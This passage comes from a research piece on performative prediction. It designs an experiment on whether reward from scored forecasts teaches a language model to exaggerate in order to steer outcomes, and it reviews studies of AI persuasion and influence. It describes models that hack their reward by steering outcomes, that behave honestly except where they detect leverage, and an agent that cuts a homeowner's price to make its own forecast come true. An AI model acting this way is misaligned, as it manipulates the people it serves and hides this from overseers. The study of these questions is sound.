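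If the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, the records generally can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the inputs. Suppose a forecaster always gives narrow bridges 0.8 and wide ones 0.4, and the council approves more narrow ones. The forecasts might have persuaded the council, or narrow bridges might be cheaper. Fitting a formula anyway can give absurd results. In a simulation using census data, the fitted model attributed everything to the prediction and estimated its effect as 1 + α, where α is the true slope, so a slope of 0.3 would be estimated as 1.3.

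The paper identifies three situations in which the records are enough:

- The predictions contain some randomness. Two similar cases then sometimes receive different predictions, as in an experiment. In the simulations, even a little noise was sufficient. The records only support conclusions about predictions that had some chance of occurring in each kind of case.
- The model's predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the world does. If outcomes would depend on income in a straight line but the predictions curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must have come through the predictions. This works only if the influence is a straight line and simply adds to the other causes.
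- The predictions come in categories. The experimenter can compare cases just above and just below the line between "low risk" and "high risk". They are nearly identical apart from the label, provided that nothing else changes abruptly at that line. Applying the result to cases far from the line again requires the influence to add to the other causes.

Language models often satisfy the first condition by accident, because their answers to the same question vary. But the variation has to be unrelated to the outcome. If the model searches for news and finds a revealing article on only one attempt, its higher forecast on that attempt reflects better information, and the records will overstate the model's influence.

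All three methods also need records of everything that affected both the prediction and the outcome. They assume that predictions don't change the inputs, and that a prediction about one case doesn't affect another case. The last assumption often fails with forecasts that many people read, since depositors who see a run forecast at one bank may withdraw their money from another.

Observational evidence can still give a useful lower bound on influence. An existing study of search advertising found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, an increase of about 21%. Hardt and colleagues used that figure as a lower bound on the search engine's performative power.

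### A small experiment to copy

This specification uses mixing, and the prompt states how the council reacts to the forecast. After giving the council's record on similar projects, the prompt continues: "The council reads this forecast. If the forecast equals the record, the chance of approval equals the record too. Each 10 points above or below it moves the chance by 3 points in the same direction." For the other slopes, the 3 changes to 0, 2, 3.5, 4 or 5.

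| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on the quadratic score produces larger exaggerations at higher slopes |
| Model | One open-weight language model with about 8 billion parameters |
| Questions | 2,400 invented votes, with 400 at each baseline of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8; a random 1,800 for training and 600 for testing, balanced across baselines |
| Prompt | Same project descriptions, length and layout at every slope; three paraphrases; a notice that the council is simulated |
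| Dial | q = αr + (1 − α)p, calculated separately for each answer |
| Slopes | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Controls | A second batch at slope 0; the 0.3 prompt with an actual slope of 0; a sham prompt with readers who have no vote |
| Runs | Six for each slope and each control, 54 in all, with different random seeds |
| Training | Reinforcement learning for 300 steps, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question |
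| Reward | 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)², minus the average for the eight answers; no division by the spread and no penalty for departing from the original model |
| Check of the slope | Scripted answers of 0.2 and 0.8 in random order; q must differ by exactly 0.6α on each question |
| Check of the reward | Scripted answers of 0.70 and 0.85 to a question with baseline 0.7; at slope 0.3, the second must earn 0.009 more |
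| Check for leaks | A classifier on 600 new prompts, half from each of two slopes, with the stated number removed; it should get 46–54% right |
| Check of belief | Ask each model for the chance of approval after forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, and divide the difference by 0.6 |
| Main measure | Average signed shift towards the likelier outcome on the test questions, with one figure per run and baseline |
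| Further test | Repeat the test questions with every model, stating a slope of 0 and then 0.3 |
| Evidence for the hypothesis | The shift rises with the slope, and at 0.3 it exceeds the shift in all three controls, with 95% intervals calculated from the runs |
| Report | Every run separately, the shift every 25 steps, and the number of runs at each slope that show no exaggeration by step 300 |

The 54 runs score about 4.1 million answers. If that is too many, the experimenter should drop the slope of 0.35 before dropping any of the controls.

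## Which dials resemble real use

The bridge experiment uses slopes from 0 to 0.5 because the best-scoring answer changes most in that range. Nobody has shown that real councils react that strongly to forecasts. The closest measurements come from experiments on how AI systems affect people's choices, clicks, donations and opinions.

### Choices after an AI prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports four studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or Box B alone. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 42–45% of people in the largest study took Box B alone, compared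 with 15% when a random device determined its contents.

The participants didn't see the prediction before they chose, so its content could not have influenced them and the slope was zero. Yet the supposed existence of a prediction changed the proportion leaving the dollar by up to 30 percentage points. An experimenter who varies only the answer will miss this kind of influence. An experimenter using simulated residents could look for it by telling some of them that a forecast exists without showing it to them.

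In the last study, 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. In one group, it always predicted that people would take both boxes, and the proportion leaving the dollar fell to 31% by the last round. In the other, it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the proportion hardly changed. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs may explain part of it. Box B was always empty in the first group, so anyone who left the dollar got nothing. In the second group, people who left the dollar still got $3 instead of $4, so they may have felt much less pressure to change their choice.

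Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, asked 754 participants how much of £2 to give to a stranger and showed some of them a prediction of their choice before they decided. A program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age and income to predict whether each person would give up to 25%, 25–50% or more than 50%. Participants who saw no prediction gave 35.8% on average, and those who saw one gave 31.5%.

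The prediction had no significant effect on how far people strayed outside the predicted range. An experimenter who asked "Will this person give between a quarter and a half?" might therefore find that the prediction doesn't affect the answer, even though the strangers received about an eighth less money. The reason for the drop is also unclear. Some participants learned that they would see no prediction because a human expert had rejected the tool. They gave only about 29%, which the content of a prediction can't explain. The control group had also read about the tool, so its existence alone doesn't explain the drop either.

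Neither experiment measures trust, which in the letter-writing example was the fraction of the distance to the published forecast that a reader's estimate moved. Psychologists call this the weight on advice. Gorny and colleagues review evidence that people favour algorithms and evidence that they avoid them. People seem readier to rely on algorithms for analytical tasks than for social or moral ones, so a single trust setting, such as the 40% in the letter-writing example, is unlikely to suit every question.

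### Clicks, donations and opinions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured a search engine's influence during ordinary use. They gave 85 people a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results, and collected 45,625 usable clicks over five months. On Google, people clicked the top result 43% of the time in its usual place. The rate fell to 24% when the extension swapped that result with the second, and to about 16% when it swapped it with the third. If we treat a ranking as a prediction of what people will click, the ranking's reachable range for that result is at least 0.27.

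On average, people clicked the first result most, whichever result it was, though Google's own top result drew more clicks in first place than its replacements did. Several different rankings would therefore have looked like good predictions, even though they were not equally good. Anyone who judged a ranking only by whether people clicked its first result would have trouble telling its accuracy from its influence.

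Political persuasion gives larger effects, at least in experiments where people have agreed to a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and members of the public in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 points for the debaters.

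The same team then tested whether AI could change what people did with real money. After a conversation of about ten minutes, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters. An answerer that outputs only a probability can't persuade this way. If it also writes an explanation, its length may affect the answerer's influence, so an experimenter who shows explanations to simulated actors should fix the length or vary it deliberately.

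Most people use chatbots for their own purposes, not to discuss a policy somebody else has chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during this kind of use. The team built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned them to three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

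Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes/no version of one question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, or eighty in all, but the subject came up in only two or three of them on average. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, but 40% still never encountered it.

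Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments had no effect on people who never encountered them, their average effect on those who did was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. This is a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark probably persuades less than a whole conversation on the subject.

An AI's influence depends on how many people it reaches as well as how strongly it persuades each of them. If these figures carried over to a referendum, open conversations with 5% of voters would move the result by about a percentage point, as much as covert persuasion of every voter. That would be enough to reverse a 50.4% to 49.6% result, but not a 60% to 40% one.

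### Risk scores that change treatment

Medical predictions influence outcomes through treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited most.

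This can improve the model's apparent performance, as in the following invented example. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 70% of the slow-growing group and 50% of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%.

A common test of such a model measures how often it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The figure rises from 0.60 before the hospital starts using the model to 0.70 afterwards. Someone who monitored only this figure would think the launch had gone well.

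Checking calibration would reveal the change in this example. A prediction of 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours was accurate before the launch and is 20 percentage points too high after it. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed the outcomes. A loss of calibration after launch is therefore an easily measured warning of leverage, although a change in the kind of patients arriving could also cause it.

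These results come from mathematics and simulations, so they don't tell us how strongly doctors respond to risk scores.

### Changing the resolution instead of the event

People can also affect how a question resolves by influencing the source that settles it. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, reports that users of the betting site Polymarket twice won bets in April 2026 on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris. The French weather service suspects that somebody tampered with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the amount bet each time was more than double the usual volume for that month's Paris temperature contracts.

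A month earlier, according to Fabian (2026) in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, bettors sent him death threats to get him to rewrite an article about an Iranian missile hitting Israel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that at least one of them also offered him a share of the winnings. Fabian briefly considered revising the article, then stood by it and went to the police.

Neither case involved an AI answerer, and the bettors had money at stake. But an AI forecast can persuade someone to place a large bet, which gives them a reason to make the forecast come true. In an experiment, f should therefore describe how the question resolves, including any errors or tampering in the source. Otherwise, the experimenter could measure zero leverage over the weather and miss considerable leverage over the recorded temperature.

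### Five features of leverage in use

Leverage differs by question and by user. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 19 per hundred searches. In the search-advertising study that Hardt and colleagues used, the first two slots differed by only about half a click per hundred viewings. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved people who had supported basic income nearly twice as far as those who had opposed it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that donors, party leaders and journalists react to published odds much more than ordinary voters do, though he gives no causal estimate of his own.

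An average slope can hide these differences, just as it can hide marked live episodes. Suppose half of a model's questions have a slope of 0 and half have a slope of 0.4, all with the bridge's baseline. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, its best answers exaggerate by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.067 if every question had a slope of 0.2.

A model can often tell from a request that it has leverage. The request might come from the council's own office, mention a newspaper deadline, or ask for a forecast "to help us decide". A model that recognises these clues can be honest in most conversations and steer the outcome in the few where it has leverage, much as the simulated therapist learned to single out gameable users. The clues can also mislead the model, because people often ask for forecasts and then ignore them.

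In most cases, an answerer's leverage depends on how people react to its answer. They can ignore a forecast, misunderstand it, resent it, or do the opposite of what it predicts. They also respond to its wording and to who else has seen it. Fabian's refusal to change his article shows that one person can stop an attempt to influence an outcome at the last step.

The influence can be delayed or can fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations and found that AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. If a forecast's influence on residents faded at the same rate as the policy effect, a slope of 0.3 in January would be about 0.04 by a vote in November, and the best answer to the bridge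 question would fall from 0.85 to 0.71. Publishing the forecast again could restore some of the effect.

Other influences grow with time. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback from a model's predictions may become noticeable only after people have used the model for a while. A short experiment can therefore overestimate an influence that fades and underestimate one that accumulates.

Finally, many copies of a model give correlated answers. In the letter-writing example, 500 residents read one published forecast, and the slope is 0.3. If each resident instead asks a separate copy of the same assistant, each answer reaches only one reader, so its slope is 0.3/500, or 0.0006. But if all the copies raise their forecasts together, the joint slope is still 0.3.

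A field experiment that changes the answer for one user at a time would therefore measure a tiny effect. Multiplying it by the number of users gives the effect of changing the answer for everyone only if people don't react to one another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner need a similar assumption to estimate a platform's power from how position affects clicks. The assumption is reasonable for search results, but would fail badly for depositors watching one another queue outside a bank.

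### A storm forecast and a personal agent

A storm forecast can change what people do without changing the storm. If a weather service gives a 90% chance that a hurricane will reach a city, people may leave and hospitals may move patients. The forecast has no leverage over "Will the hurricane reach the city?", but it may have a great deal over "Will the coastal motorway be full by noon?" Its leverage over "Will more than 50 people die?" is probably negative, because fewer people will be in the city if the hurricane hits.

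Fybish and Susnjak give weather prediction as an area where feedback is less common than in medicine or product recommendations. This is true of questions about the weather itself. But a model trained only on such questions could still be asked about evacuations, where the same honest probability affects the outcome.

A personal agent, by contrast, can carry out its own advice. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent whether her flat will sell by June. The agent says there is a 90% chance, then writes the advertisement, answers buyers and suggests a price. If its reward depends on the accuracy of the forecast, it can earn a nearly perfect score by answering 100% instead and lowering its suggested price until somebody buys, which may cost the owner thousands of pounds.

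This agent does more than answer. Its leverage may be close to 1 for some questions, and it can plainly see this because it knows which tasks it will carry out. After answering, it can also decide how hard to work toward an outcome. Mixing at a high slope imitates the size of this influence, but a fixed formula leaves out the later decisions. Studying those decisions would require giving the model a second action after its forecast, such as setting the price.

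### How the dials compare

The table rates each dial on the five features, based on judgement rather than measurement. "Good" means the dial usually has the feature, "fair" means the experimenter can add or approximate it, and "poor" means the dial lacks it.

| Dial | Differs by question and user | Visible to the model | Passes through people | Can be delayed | Correlated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
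| Mixing | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Live share, hidden | Fair | Poor | Depends on the live episodes | Fair | Fair |
| Live share, marked | Good | Good | Depends on the live episodes | Fair | Fair |
| Computerised actors | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Language-model actors | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good |

Mixing resembles real use more than its reputation for artificiality suggests. With a few lines of code, the experimenter can give each question its own slope, reduce the slope as the resolution date gets further away, or calculate the outcome from the average answer of several copies of the AI. Mixing rates only fair on visibility, because the prompt has to state a number that no real user would know. It also involves no people, which is harder to fix.

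A live share sets how often an influence operates and can be combined with any of the other dials. In live episodes, the answer can affect the outcome through mixing, which involves no people, or through simulated residents. Hiding which episodes are live removes a clue that a model would often have in real use, so a hidden live share can make steering look rarer than it would be there.

Computerised actors do well on delay and on correlated copies. The forecasting markets described earlier ran for many rounds and set each price from the average of several forecasts. But their traders follow fixed rules, so they can't become suspicious or respond to an argument. Language-model actors can do both, though perhaps not as people would. They rate only fair on delay because they need memory to carry an influence forward, and memory can also change the slope during the experiment.

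### Matching the live share to the use

The live share should reflect how the developer trains the model, not how many people read its answers. This table uses the bridge question with a slope of 0.3 in live episodes.

| Use to imitate | Live share | Best answer in live episodes, if hidden | Best answer in live episodes, if marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on past questions | 0 | No live episodes | No live episodes |
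| Training that includes occasional consultation | About 3% | 0.702 | 0.85 |
| Training on forecasts that people constantly rely on | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

To imitate a model trained only on past questions, the experimenter should train with no leverage and then test with some. Earlier forecasts may have influenced the past outcomes, but the new model's answers can't change them.

The 3% live share for occasional consultation is only an illustration, so experiments need to try a range. In the covert persuasion experiment, basic income came up in about 2–4% of the minimum number of conversations, which suggests a starting point for topics users seldom raise. Live shares of 1%, 3% and 10%, each with and without a mark, would cover a reasonable range.

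With constant reliance, the live share is 100%, but the slope can still be small if the council reads every forecast and usually ignores it.

A real council votes only once. If a developer scores several answers to the same question against that one vote, this removes the reward for steering, as we saw earlier. The reward remains if the developer samples one answer, publishes it and compares its score with scores on other questions. An experimenter who wants to imitate a particular company's training therefore needs to know how the company compares scores as well as how often people read the answers.

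### Mixing or simulated actors

The case for mixing is that the experimenter sets the slope exactly and can repeat the same test with another model a year later.

Supporters of simulated actors can reply that readers who care about newspapers or councils want to know whether the model recognises its influence over people, and whether it uses that influence without an equation in the prompt. Mixing alone can't show either of these things.

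The two sides are closer than they look. If the actors see only the probability and the computer looks up their recorded reactions, those reactions are a response function, which the computer could use even if actors were never mentioned. The two sides then disagree only about whether the function has a realistic shape and whether the prompt describes a realistic situation.

An experimenter can test the second part directly by first training a model under mixing at a slope of 0.3, with the formula in the prompt. The experimenter then gives the model new bridge questions in which simulated residents read the forecast and write to the council. The new prompts describe how readily the residents write and how the council treats their letters, but don't state the slope. In half of the questions, the prompt says that the forecast will stay private. The baseline is 0.7 in both halves.

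If the model answers about 0.85 when residents read the forecast and 0.70 when they don't, it has carried its strategy over from a formula to people, which would be good evidence that training under mixing teaches something relevant to real use. If it answers 0.85 in both cases, it has learned a habit of exaggerating. If it answers 0.70 in both, it may have learned only how to handle the formula, or it may have failed to work out the residents' influence. The earlier check of the model's beliefs about the slope would help distinguish these two explanations.

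An experimenter needs human data to get the shape of the curve right. Before claiming that simulated actors behave like people, the experimenter should check whether they reproduce a measured human result. For example, the actors could take part in a copy of the basic-income experiment. If a passing remark moves them by 10 percentage points, they are far too easy to persuade, since eight weeks of such remarks moved people by about 1 point. If an open conversation moves them by only 2 points, they are too hard to persuade. The experimenter should choose the actors' settings using one study and test them on another, because with enough settings almost any simulation can match a single result.

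Mixing is therefore the better starting point for testing whether leverage affects a model's answers. If it does, the next step is to keep the same response function and replace the formula with a description of readers. Live actors are worth the extra effort when the experiment depends on something a recorded curve can't capture, such as persuasive wording, memory or residents who influence one another.

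### What an artificial dial can show

The two kinds of persuasion experiment suggest that results from mixing can tell us something about real use, even though no council sets its vote with a random number and a formula. An open conversation with a chatbot in a survey is also artificial, because somebody else chooses the subject and the participant is paid to take part. It still showed correctly that a chatbot can change opinions on basic income. But it would have overstated the size of the change in everyday use, which was about a tenth as large for covert persuasion.

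Mixing can provide the same kind of evidence. If models trained at a slope of 0.3 exaggerate more than all three control groups, then rewarding influence can produce steering in those models, even though the council is artificial. But an exaggeration of 0.15 in the experiment is no reason to expect 0.15 in a newspaper, where the slope, the readers and the training are all different.

The reply is limited because a model might exaggerate only when the formula prompts it to calculate the best answer, and not in ordinary use. The test with a described audience is meant to detect this. A negative result is even weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a model that answers 0.70 under mixing might behave differently when a real person asks for help with a decision.

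The size of the effect has to be measured in real use, which is harder for public events than for clicks. A forecasting service could do this without publishing false probabilities by varying how it rounds. When its forecast is about 0.72, it could publish 0.70 or 0.75 at random and compare how often the events occur. At a slope of 0.3, the chance of the event would differ by only 1.5 percentage points between the two versions, so the service would need roughly 15,000 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
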